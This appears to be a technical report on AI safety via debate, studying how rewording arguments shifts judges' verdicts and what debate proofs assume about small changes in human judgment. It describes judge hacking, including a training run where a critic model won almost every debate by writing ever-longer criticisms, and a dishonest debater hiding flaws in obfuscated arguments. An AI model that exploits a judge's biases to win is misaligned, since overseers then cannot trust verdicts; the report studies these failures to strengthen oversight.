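# Measuring how much judges' verdicts move when arguments are reworded

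## Judges, verdicts and edits in AI debate

AI safety via debate, or debate, is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a less capable AI model, decides which has won. Debate rewards good arguments only if the judge responds to their content, but judges may also respond to their phrasing. Researchers can measure the effect of phrasing by rewording an argument, showing the versions to judges and comparing the verdicts.

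Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the basic game in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. One system's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximize its probability of winning. Developers would train the systems by having them play this game repeatedly, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a debater that lies will usually lose, because its opponent can point out a flaw that the judge would not have found alone. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that must be tested in each setting.

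Some evidence suggests that debate helps human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people read AI debates about little-known developments in science and technology. By design, about half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Judges picked the correct statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% of the time after it. More than four in ten verdicts were still wrong, and a debater trained to win has a reason to look for ways to sway judges other than being right. Researchers call exploiting a judge's weaknesses "judge hacking."

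### A debate about one study

Suppose a researcher wants to combine the existing studies on whether caffeine improves learning in college students, leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, use this case to illustrate their version of debate. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, disagree about one of the studies, a trial with 200 students that ended in an exam. Alice argues that the study has a clear flaw. Bob argues that it does not. Alice could put her main point in either of these ways:

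- "Forty of the 200 students quit the trial before the exam, and the researchers left them out of the analysis."
- "Forty of the 200 students abandoned the trial before the exam, and the authors excluded them from the analysis."

Suppose that 62% of judges side with Alice when they read the "quit" version and 57% when they read the "abandoned" version, while Bob's reply and the rest of the debate stay the same. (The trial, the sentences and the percentages are invented.) Alice's case is equally good in both versions, because they report the same facts and support the same conclusion, but she wins five more debates in every hundred by choosing "quit". A system that learns from wins and losses will tend to pick up such choices, even if no one intended it to.

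Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe a cruder example, which arose during training, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Google model to play both roles in debates about mathematics problems, writing a solution in one role and criticizing it in the other, with a weaker model as judge. The judge voted eight times on each debate, and each side's reward was based on its share of the votes. Under that kind of reward, Alice would earn 0.62 on average with one wording and 0.57 with the other. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long text. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this. Longer criticisms can contain more substance, so length is not purely a matter of wording, but substance does not explain why the critic won almost every time, against right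 and wrong solutions alike.

In the runs without word limits, such advantages did not cancel out, even though both debaters usually run on the same model and can learn the same tricks. The two roles involved different tasks, and the judge's preference for longer arguments helped one role much more than the other.

### Measuring a change of verdict

The **verdict probability** *p*(*x*) of a text *x* is the chance that a judge drawn from a chosen pool rules for a given side after reading it. If *x* is the "quit" version of the debate and the side is Alice's, *p*(*x*) = 0.62. The pool is part of the definition because professional statisticians and first-year students might respond differently to the same sentence.

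Verdicts should be described with probabilities because judges disagree with each other, and one judge may decide differently on another day. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theory therefore represents human judgment as an oracle, which answers a question yes or no with some probability of each. In their account of the caffeine example, Alice has to estimate the probability that a human would say the study has a clear flaw. Suppose she answers 3/4. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who say there is a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4. Any wording that moves this share can therefore change who wins.

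The **verdict shift**, written δ, is the absolute difference in verdict probability between two versions *x* and *x*′:

δ = |*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*′)| = |0.62 − 0.57| = 0.05

The verdict shift in the example is five percentage points. Because the shift is an absolute value, it doesn't show whether the change was up or down. Alice cares about the direction, since she wants the version that wins more often, but a guarantee that verdicts are stable has to limit changes in both directions.

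The **flip rate** is the share of cases in which the same judge gives different verdicts on the two versions. It is easy to confuse with the verdict shift but can be much larger. Imagine that 100 judges read both versions. Of these, 47 side with Alice both times, 28 side with Bob both times, 15 side with Alice only on the "quit" version, and 10 side with Alice only on the "abandoned" version. The totals for Alice are 62 and 57, so the verdict shift is still five points, but 25 judges changed their verdicts, so the flip rate is 25%. The same totals are compatible with flip rates from 5%, if every change goes in the same direction, to 81%. A high flip rate can also come from inconsistent judges, who would have changed some of their verdicts on rereading the identical text.

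### Which edits should change a verdict

**Edit size** measures how far apart two versions are on a stated scale. One simple scale counts the words inserted, deleted or replaced. Turning the "quit" version into the "abandoned" version takes five changes: "quit" becomes "abandoned," "researchers" becomes "authors," "left" becomes "excluded," "out" is deleted and "of" becomes "from." The same pair might score close to zero if readers rated how much the meaning differs, so an edit size is hard to interpret without its scale.

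The size of an edit also does not determine whether the verdict should change. Replacing "Forty" with "Four" in Alice's sentence changes only one word, but leaving out four of 200 students would hardly be a clear flaw, so a judge who should accept the original argument should reject the new one. Even punctuation can matter this much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to misplaced commas in laws and contracts that cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

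In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort edits by whether they change the correct verdict. In the rest of this report, a **meaning-preserving edit** changes the wording but not the correct verdict, while a **meaning-changing edit** changes the correct verdict. Either kind of edit can be as short as two words or as long as a paragraph.

An experimenter can't classify an edit as meaning-preserving from its text alone, because the classification depends on what the judge has to decide. Making a sentence more formal preserves its meaning if the question is whether a study has a flaw, but not if the question is which debater has the more suitable tone. Chen and colleagues had human annotators decide whether an edit changed the correct verdict, on the grounds that letting a model decide would amount to testing a model against itself. They also kept hedges out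 of their meaning-preserving edits, since "the study has a flaw" and "the study may have a flaw" commit Alice to different claims.

Experiments need both edits that preserve meaning and edits that should change the verdict, because a judge who always ruled for Alice, whatever the debate said, would show no verdict shift on any rewording. Chen and colleagues tested seven AI models as judges of whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. With the judges set to a comparable level of steadiness, they kept their verdicts on 94.5% of meaning-preserving edits, but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them.

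### The call for human experiments

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, made the early case for studying debate through experiments on people. They expected debate to act as an amplifier, so that a judge willing to correct a bias once somebody points it out could reach better answers than they would alone, while a judge who welcomes support for a bias could become more biased. This suggested that debate might work only for judges above some threshold of ability, and they did not know whether people are above it. Because AI systems could not yet debate well in natural language, Irving and Askell proposed using human debaters instead and asked social scientists to help design the studies.

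One of Irving and Askell's suggestions is close to a rewording experiment. It builds on a study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent about 5,000 résumés in response to real job advertisements, randomly using White-sounding or African American-sounding names. The name significantly changed the chance of a response, although the résumés were otherwise identical. Irving and Askell proposed adding a few steps of debate to see whether judges would then discriminate less. They noted that such an experiment can work even if nobody knows which candidates deserve a call, since most people would agree that the name should not affect the answer. Similarly, an experimenter can be confident that Alice's two sentences, with "quit" and "abandoned", deserve the same verdict without knowing what that verdict is.

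Seven years later, no published study appears to have given human debate judges versions of one argument that differ only in wording. The *Cognitive Science* research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, calls for experiments with human subjects on how small perturbations affect oversight protocols such as debate. It lists this among the questions on which the institute knew of no prior work.

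*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of rewording. In the study, 369 people each judged one AI debate about a detective story. In most of the debates, Liu and colleagues had altered one side's style of argument while keeping the facts of the story fixed. Verdicts moved toward the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). But most of the alterations changed more than the wording. Some introduced fallacies, and the longer arguments contained an additional reason. Adding jargon was the closest to pure rewording, and its estimated effect of 7.2 points was not statistically significant. The study also used only altered debates that had already changed at least one AI model's verdict, so the 8.6-point average probably overstates the effect of an arbitrary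 change of style.

### Three questions to keep apart

Researchers can use a rewording experiment to test whether verdicts move at all, whether they move more than noise would produce, and whether they move more per unit of edit than a debate protocol allows. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a test in which two AI judges had to find the faulty step in a record of reasoning, before and after another model paraphrased that step. GPT-4.1 was right 61.1% of the time on the original text and 62.5% on the paraphrase. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 58.6% to 58.9%. Neither change was distinguishable from zero, but the 95% interval for GPT-4.1 ran from a fall of 2.2 points to a rise of 4.9, so the test could have missed a change almost as large as the one in Alice's debate. Accuracy can also stay level while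 individual answers change, if about as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

Noise causes the opposite mistake, making wording seem to matter when it doesn't. Suppose Alice's two sentences were equally persuasive, and an experimenter showed each to a separate group of 100 judges. About half of such experiments would find a gap of five percentage points or more by chance. The experimenter therefore needs to measure how large a gap appears when wording has no effect, for instance by having judges rule on the identical text twice.

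The **judge sensitivity constant**, written *L*, is an estimate or upper bound on the verdict shift per unit of edit size. In the example, a shift of 0.05 over five changed words comes to 0.01 per word. *L* describes a particular pool of judges and set of texts. Whether a real verdict shift matters for debate also depends on the protocol's **tolerance**, the largest shift at which its guarantee still holds. Mathematical guarantees for debate come with conditions on how far small changes in judgment can spread, such as the stability requirement in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A five-point shift could be harmless under one protocol, while a one-point shift, too small for most experiments to detect, could exceed the tolerance of another.

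## What debate proofs assume about small changes in judgment

Theorists have proved that certain forms of debate favor honest debaters. Each proof describes a protocol, which sets the rules for the debaters and how the judge decides the result, and shows that it has two properties. A protocol has **completeness** if a debater defending a correct answer can win whatever the opponent does. It has **soundness** if a debater defending a wrong answer will tend to lose to an opponent who plays well. Some of the proofs' assumptions limit how much the outcome can change when people's answers change a little.

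### Human answers inside a long computation

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a task such as the caffeine review as a written plan that a machine *M* carries out step by step. Most steps are mechanical, such as searching a database or running a regression. Others require a person to answer a question, such as whether a study contains a clear flaw. The oracle *O* supplies the person's answers, each drawn independently, and the probability that it answers yes to question *z* is P[*O*(*z*) = 1]. If *z* is the text of a debate, this is the verdict probability *p*(*z*).

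Random replies make the machine's output random too. In the theory, *M* solves a problem if it outputs yes more than two-thirds of the time when the right answer is yes, and less than one-third of the time when the right answer is no. A long plan can meet this standard and still be fragile. Suppose a plan checks 100 studies and reports "all sound" only if a person clears every one of them. If people always clear each study, the plan always reports "all sound." If they clear each study 99% of the time, it does so only 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37, so a change of one percentage point in people's answers moves the output by 63 points.

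Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore add a condition. A machine *M* is ***K*-Lipschitz** at oracle *O* if, for every other oracle *O*′,

sup<sub>*x*</sub> |P[*M*<sup>*O*</sup>(*x*) = 1] − P[*M*<sup>*O*′</sup>(*x*) = 1]| < *K* · sup<sub>*z*</sub> |P[*O*(*z*) = 1] − P[*O*′(*z*) = 1]|

Here "sup" means the largest value, and *M*<sup>*O*</sup> is the machine running with answers from *O*. The left side is the largest change in the machine's chance of outputting yes on any input *x*. The right side is *K*, the **machine Lipschitz constant**, times the largest change in people's chance of answering yes on any question *z*.

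In the plan with 100 studies, *K* is about 100. A drop of a tenth of a percentage point in people's answers lowers the output by 9.5 percentage points, or 95 times as much. This ratio approaches 100 as the drop shrinks, but can't exceed it. If two oracles differ by at most δ on every question, their answers to one question can be matched up so that they disagree with probability at most δ, so the chance of any disagreement over 100 questions is at most 100δ. The same argument applies to every plan, so *K* grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, *T*.

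A small change in the answers need not grow at all. If the plan picked one of the 100 studies at random and reported what a person said about it, the output would change no more than the answers did, and *K* would be about 1.

*K* also depends on where people's opinions start, which is why the definition includes the phrase "at oracle *O*." For example, a plan might ask 101 people the same question and go with the majority. If people are evenly split, raising each person's chance of saying yes from 50% to 51% raises the chance of a yes majority from 50% to about 58%, so *K* is at least 8. If 75% of people say yes, a drop to 74% has practically no effect on the outcome, but *K* is still about 3 because the definition also covers changes large enough to overturn the majority.

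### How the protocol settles a dispute

The protocol lets a verifier, meaning the human judges together with the rules for using their answers, check a plan of this kind without carrying it out. Alice claims that the plan's output is yes, Bob denies it, and they go through the plan together. Each step works as follows:

1. Alice states the probability that the step will produce a yes. If the step asks people a question, this is her prediction of how often they would say yes.
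2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the numbers and drops any whole part, so neither debater controls the result as long as the other chooses at random.
3. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the protocol records a yes for that step, and otherwise a no.
4. Bob accepts or objects. If he accepts, the debate moves to the next step. If he objects, the debate ends, and the verifier checks Alice's probability for that one step.

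If Bob never objects, the answer recorded at the last step decides the debate. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) includes code for this loop, which calls the verifier only when Bob rejects Alice's probability. People therefore answer at most one question per debate, however long the plan is, although they have to answer it many times.

The protocol sets *d* to 150*K*, rounded up to a whole number. When Bob objects, the verifier collects *r* = 192*d*² log 100 answers to the disputed question, where log is the natural logarithm. Alice loses if her probability differs from the share of yes answers by 1/(4*d*) or more.

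For *K* = 1, *d* is 150 and the threshold is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. The sample size is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million answers. If Alice had predicted that 75% of people would find a flaw in the study, the measured share would have to fall between about 74.83% and 75.17% for her to win.

An honest Alice can use her own model of human judgment to estimate the true probability to within 1/(8*d*), here 1/1,200. With a probability of at least 98%, the verifier's sample estimate is also within 1/1,200 of the true probability, in which case the two estimates differ by less than 1/600 and Alice passes. Bob objects only if his own estimate differs from Alice's by at least 1/(2*d*), or 1/300. If Alice misstates a probability by 3/(4*d*), or 1/200, an honest Bob will almost certainly object, and the verifier will almost certainly agree with him.

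Alice might get away with smaller misstatements, and she could make one at every step, but the Lipschitz condition limits their combined effect. Her stated probabilities amount to a different oracle *O*′, which differs from *O* by less than 1/*d* on every question. Replacing *O* with *O*′ therefore moves the output by less than *K*/*d*, which is at most 1/150. After allowing for this shift and the other small chances of error, Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee that an honest Alice wins at least 3/5 of the time when she is right, and that she wins at most 2/5 of the time against an honest Bob when she is wrong.

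The number of human answers needed rises with the square of *K*. At *K* = 10, the threshold shrinks to 1/6,000, and one dispute takes about two billion answers. The protocol saves human effort only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of the plan's length. For the plan that needs all 100 studies cleared, asking people about every study would take far less effort.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not try to make the constants small. Their sample size comes from a loose form of the Chernoff bound, a formula for how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. Hoeffding's inequality, also standard, gives the same 98% assurance with about 3.3 million answers. Irving explained that the 3/5 figure only has to exceed 1/2, since people can repeat a debate and take the majority result.

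*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* is a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It uses different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise anyone in doubt to trust those over the published ones. Its Lipschitz condition is also slightly weaker, because it has to hold only for the input under debate, while the published one has to hold for every input the machine might receive. The 20 million answers are thus enough for the published protocol at *K* = 1, but a better analysis could lower the number.

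Collecting 20 million human answers to one question is impractical. Developers usually train a reward model, an AI model that imitates human judgments, on a limited number of them, and a verifier could easily sample from such a model. The oracle in the theorem would then be the reward model, so the wording effects that matter would be those on the reward model's judgments.

### Stability in prover-estimator debate

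Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out every step of her argument. For a large piece of software, that would mean documenting how and why each part works. Recursive debate avoids this by having Alice split a claim into a few subclaims and Bob pick one to challenge. They repeat this with the challenged subclaim until a person can judge what is left.

In recursive debate, Alice can hide a flaw where nobody can find it. Suppose she claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. Alice splits the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these subclaims is false but not which one, so he can only guess. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

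*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* has Bob estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, so he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice chooses the subclaim on which the debate continues and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. In every round, the protocol draws a set of answers from Bob's probabilities, works out what they imply for the parent claim, and compares the result with the probability Bob gave it earlier. Alice receives a reward proportional to the inconsistency if she named its direction correctly, and a penalty if she named it wrongly. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities.

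When there is a hidden flaw in one of 100 subclaims, an honest Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Every subclaim then gets a 99% probability of being true. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't do better and earns almost nothing.

A dishonest Bob can use the same numbers against a sound argument. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true and the main claim needs every one of them. Bob says that one subclaim is false, without saying which, and concludes that the main claim is false. He is completely wrong about the main claim, but his probability for each subclaim is off by only one percentage point, so Alice can show only a tiny error whichever subclaim she picks.

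The protocol excludes such cases by requiring stability. A decomposition has **ρ-stability** if, for every ε > 0, drawing the subclaim answers from any joint distribution in which each is wrong with probability at most ε makes the implied answer to the main claim wrong with probability at most ρε. The argument that needs all 100 subclaims has ρ = 100, since a 1% chance of error in each subclaim can make the main answer wrong with certainty.

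Three coauthors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed a mistake in the first version of the definition, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. The original limited changes in conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others. The corrected version limits changes in marginal probabilities, meaning the chance that each subclaim is true taken by itself. In Bob's trick against the 100 true subclaims, each marginal probability is off by one point. But given that the first 99 subclaims are true, the last one is certainly false in his story, so that conditional probability is off by 100 points. The corrected definition is harder to satisfy because it covers Bob's trick, which the original left out.

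Many arguments that weigh evidence do satisfy this assumption with a small ρ. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and 40 of 60 studies do. To remove the majority, Bob has to get at least ten of the 40 supporting studies misjudged. If he picks ten at random, the majority always disappears, and each supporting study is misjudged 1/4 of the time. The conclusion is therefore wrong four times as often as any single supporting study is misjudged. No other choice of errors does more damage, so ρ = 4. If each study were misjudged at most 5% of the time, the conclusion would be wrong at most 20% of the time, however the errors were combined.

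Only completeness depends on stability. If Bob is badly wrong about a claim, an honest Alice needs him to be noticeably wrong about one of its subclaims or to contradict himself. With ρ-stability, a consistent Bob who is off by ε on the claim must be off by at least ε/ρ on some subclaim. Because the error can shrink in each round, the protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ each time, so that what Alice wins when she finally catches Bob outweighs what she lost before. Soundness holds even without stability, because an honest Bob can always produce probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, using only moderately more computation than she does.

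An unstable argument therefore makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Alice may fail to establish something true, because the protocol treats her correct argument just like an obfuscated one. It should not reward her for something false, at least on average over many questions. This holds only if we take the human judgment in the last round as the truth, so it doesn't protect against a clever phrase that changes that judgment.

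### The price of a sensitive argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and commits to a yes or no answer for each. Bob can then either show that the main answer is too sensitive to the subclaims, in which case Alice loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random and continue the debate there. When only one question is left, a person answers it.

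Bob measures delicacy with **fractional block sensitivity**, a quantity from the study of how many inputs an algorithm has to read. He gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of errors that would reverse the main answer has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight across all subclaims. It equals the smallest ρ for which the decomposition is ρ-stable, except that Bob calculates it from the answers Alice has claimed instead of the correct ones, so he doesn't need to know whether any subclaim is true.

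Bob uses the same weights to choose a subclaim at random, picking each with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's main answer is wrong, correcting her false subclaims would reverse it, and those subclaims have a combined weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. After *d* levels, he has caught Alice with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.

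The table gives ρ for several ways a claim might depend on 99 papers. If a majority decides and *m* papers support the claim, then *m* − 49 of them must be wrong to reverse the result, so ρ = *m*/(*m* − 49). The last column assumes three levels with the same ρ at each.

| How the claim depends on 99 papers | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority decides, all 99 support it | 2.0 | 8 |
| Majority decides, 66 support it | 3.9 | 59 |
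| Majority decides, 55 support it | 9.2 | 770 |
| Majority decides, 50 support it | 50 | 125,000 |
| Every paper must support it | 99 | 970,299 |

One debate catches a false claim only some of the time, so the protocol must run on the order of ρ<sup>*d*</sup> times, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the length of the question. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and about 290 runs catch it with 99% probability. That is far less work than checking all 970,299 questions at the bottom of the tree. With 50 supporting papers out of 99, most of this advantage disappears. Li and colleagues think it is reasonable to reject such arguments, since each step relies on fuzzy human judgment.

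They also proved that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgment only by asking questions. Suppose the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different and every level has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Someone who asks few questions will then probably miss a set of changed answers that reverses the main result. To be right 90% of the time, Bob and the judge together must ask at least 0.8ρ<sup>*d*</sup> questions, or 52 when ρ = 4 and *d* = 3. This count includes questions that Bob answers from his own model of human judgment. Combining the approach with doubly-efficient debate could reduce the human's part to answering a single question, but the debaters would then have to work through the whole tree.

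The new protocol's guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate. They hold for each question, not just on average, and each debater has an honest strategy that works no matter how the other plays, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's.

A related idea removes the second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, proved that a single AI system can convince a human verifier if the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. They suggest making computations robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Rephrasing helps only if people make different errors on different phrasings, which they won't do if every version contains the same misleading detail.

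### From changed answers to changed words

*K* and ρ describe how a computation reacts when people's answers change, not how people's answers change when the wording does. A plan that asks a single question has a *K* of about 1 even if a misplaced comma would reverse every judge's verdict, and a plan that needs 100 studies cleared has a *K* of 100 even if judges ignore wording entirely. Theorists can often work out *K* or ρ from the structure of an argument, but finding the judge sensitivity constant *L*, the verdict shift per unit of edit size, requires experiments on judges.

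To connect the two, treat rewording as a change of oracle. Let φ be a rewording rule, which turns each question *z* into a reworded question φ(*z*). It might replace "quit" with "abandoned" wherever the word appears. Asking people the reworded questions is the same as using a new oracle, written *O*∘φ, which answers *z* the way *O* would answer φ(*z*):

(*O*∘φ)(*z*) = *O*(φ(*z*))

Let δ now stand for the largest verdict shift that the rule causes on any question:

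δ = sup<sub>*z*</sub> |P[*O*(*z*) = 1] − P[*O*(φ(*z*)) = 1]|

The Lipschitz condition covers every other oracle, so it covers *O*∘φ. Putting *O*∘φ in the place of *O*′ gives, for any δ above zero,

|P[*M*<sup>*O*</sup>(*x*) = 1] − P[*M*<sup>*O*∘φ</sup>(*x*) = 1]| < *K*δ

Rewording every question therefore moves the output by less than *K*δ. If the shift from 62% to 57% in Alice's debate were the largest that a rule caused, the output would move by less than 5 points at *K* = 1 and less than 15 points at *K* = 3. When the correct answer is yes, the output starts above two-thirds, so it stays above one-half as long as *K*δ is at most 1/6. The real margin is somewhat smaller because the debate adds its own errors.

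If *L* is an upper bound on judges' sensitivity to rewording, and the rule never makes an edit larger than *s*, then δ is at most *Ls* and the output moves by less than *KLs*. An average *L* would not be enough, because δ refers to the question on which wording matters most.

The result holds even when φ is designed to sway the judge. A debater who picks the most persuasive wording for each question is also following a rule, provided that the choice depends only on the question, so the bound holds with δ equal to the largest shift the debater can cause. The bound also applies to edits that change the meaning, although in that case the output should change.

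The dispute check is much stricter than the bound on the output. Suppose Alice predicts 62% for the "quit" version, Bob objects, and the verifier shows people the "abandoned" version. They side with her 57% of the time. At *K* = 1 her error must be less than 1/600, so she loses even though her prediction for the original text was perfect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem in theory because the debaters and the verifier put exactly the same text to the oracle. Anyone running the protocol would have to do the same, so staff could not tidy up a question before showing it to people.

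The two protocols based on ρ assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, so a small verdict shift has no direct meaning in them. One way to apply them is to treat the majority view of the judge pool as the oracle's answer. A shift from 52% to 47% then reverses the answer, while an equal shift from 62% to 57% has no effect. Suppose a randomly chosen rewording reverses the majority answer to each question at the bottom of the tree with probability at most ε. If every level is ρ-stable, errors grow by a factor of at most ρ per level, so over *d* levels the final answer changes with probability at most ρ<sup>*d*</sup>ε. With ρ = 4 and three levels, rewordings that reverse 1% of the bottom-level answers could change the final answer up to 64% of the time.

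## Making sets of reworded arguments with language models

To measure δ, researchers need pairs of arguments that differ in wording but deserve the same verdict. Language models can write them cheaply. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, paid roughly $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews and then rewrite each result. But models often change more than the prompt asks for. If a rewrite drops a "perhaps" or adds a fact, judges may have good reason to change their verdicts, and an experimenter could mistake sound judgment for sensitivity to phrasing.

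### From a source argument to a checked edit

Published studies use various parts of the following procedure:

1. Choose a source argument and write down the question the judge will answer.
2. Ask a language model for one edit of a named type, such as more formal wording.
3. Run a script that discards any version whose length falls outside a set band.
4. Ask a model from a different family whether the two versions make the same claims.
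5. Ask people, without telling them which version is the original, whether both deserve the same verdict.
6. Keep or discard each version by a rule written down before the experiment starts.

In a debate, the source argument also has a reply, which may quote it. If Bob quotes Alice's word "quit" and the experimenter changes that word in her argument, Bob appears to misquote her. The experimenter should therefore leave unchanged any wording that the other side repeats.

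Naming the type of edit limits what the model changes. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) breaks paraphrases down into small operations, such as replacing a word, reordering a sentence or adding words. Chen and colleagues, who tested AI models as judges of scientific claims, asked for one operation at a time. For meaning-preserving edits, their prompt required the reworded claim to cover the same population and conditions, with the same degree of certainty. It also ruled out new facts and required a length within 10% of the original.

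Models don't reliably keep rewrites to a requested length. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, asked for rewrites within 15% of the original length, and 16 of 80 missed the target. Chen and colleagues discarded 24.2% of their pairs before any person saw them, mostly because of length.

Scripts can also catch some changes of meaning. When Chen and colleagues asked a model for longer versions of sentences, it often added phrases such as "as is well known," which read like filler but add a claim. In 67.4% of the first 46 pairs, most annotators thought one sentence claimed more than the other. Three revisions of the prompt did not solve the problem, but a script that searched for a fixed list of such phrases brought the share down to 10.9%.

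### Checking with a second model

*Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse* (2026) warns that a model that selects among its own rewrites may favor its own style. To avoid this bias, Chen and colleagues used one family of models to write the edits, another to check them and a third to judge. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), the checking model received the original and the rewrite in random order, and a person could overrule it.

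Even a separate checker can miss many changes in meaning. Kaliutau changed the meaning of one sentence in each of 80 passages, for example by replacing "often" with "always," and asked four models whether the new passage preserved the meaning of the original. The models also judged versions in which Gemma 4 had reworded everything except that sentence. The right answer was always no, and the table shows how often each model said yes.

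| Checking model | Planted change only | Surrounding text reworded too | Reworded text, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

Gemma was checking its own rewording, but it was also the most lenient model when the planted change was the only change, so favoritism may not be the reason for its result. Models using the checklist had to compare every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and cause, and reject changes in certainty even if the gist was the same. DeepSeek approved one passage without the checklist, despite noting a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift," but rejected the same passage when it used the checklist.

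The checklist may also make models reject good paraphrases, but Kaliutau did not test this. A review of 24 of the reworded passages found another possible change of meaning in 20 of them. Having a model edit one sentence at a time gives it fewer chances to introduce such changes and makes them easier to spot.

### Confirming the edits with people

People should make the final decision on each rewording because models can reverse a claim even during light editing. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise student essays about self-driving cars. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons." Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits." It also removed the "perhaps" from the student's conclusion that America was not ready for the cars.

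Such mistakes may be uncommon in some kinds of text. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that four of its authors compared 20 Reddit posts with model rewrites and rated their similarity of meaning at 2.97 out of 3 on average. But a three-point scale can miss a lost qualifier, and 20 pairs are too few to show that serious errors are rare.

Chen and colleagues asked three paid annotators to compare 478 pairs of sentences. The annotators saw each pair in random order, along with the evidence, but did not know which sentence was the original or what the edit was supposed to do. They said which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported, and quoted the words that overstated the evidence. Chen and colleagues had decided beforehand to exclude any type of edit on which the annotators' pairwise agreement fell below 75%.

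This rule removed two of the five types of meaning-preserving edit: padding a sentence (69% agreement) and adding a clause that restated something already there (40%). One annotator often thought that a fuller description made a larger claim, as when "aerosols" became "aerosols, the artificially designed particles," while the other two rarely did. For the other three types (formal wording, reordered clauses and new formatting), 96 of 98 edits passed.

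Chen and colleagues used raw agreement because kappa, a common measure that corrects for agreement by chance, can make an easy task look unreliable. On formal rewording the annotators agreed 97.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.324 because nearly all their answers were "same."

The people who check the edits should see both versions side by side and should not serve as judges in the experiment. If they read only one version, a persuasive phrase could sway them as it would a judge, and the experimenter would discard the edits that matter most. The rule for discarding edits must also not depend on the verdicts, or the experimenter could remove inconvenient results by deciding afterward that the meaning had changed.

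Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, used rewrites to find out which surface features sway panels of AI judges. In their analysis, a larger sample reduces the sampling error but not the error from imperfect rewrites. Rewording judges' instructions requires the same care as rewording arguments. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, had to rebuild a benchmark whose faults included a reworded instruction that reversed the meaning of the answers.

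### Why experiments need two kinds of edit

Chen and colleagues use two numbers to describe a judge. Invariance, *S*, is the share of meaning-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same. Sensitivity, *R*, is the share of meaning-changing edits after which the verdict changes.

Meaning-preserving edits alone cannot expose a judge who always rules for Alice. That judge has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0, while a judge who changes the verdict after every edit has *S* = 0 and *R* = 1. Averaging the two numbers gives both judges 0.5, although neither has considered what the argument says. Chen and colleagues proved that every combination of *S* and *R* is possible, so we cannot infer anything about *R* from a high *S*.

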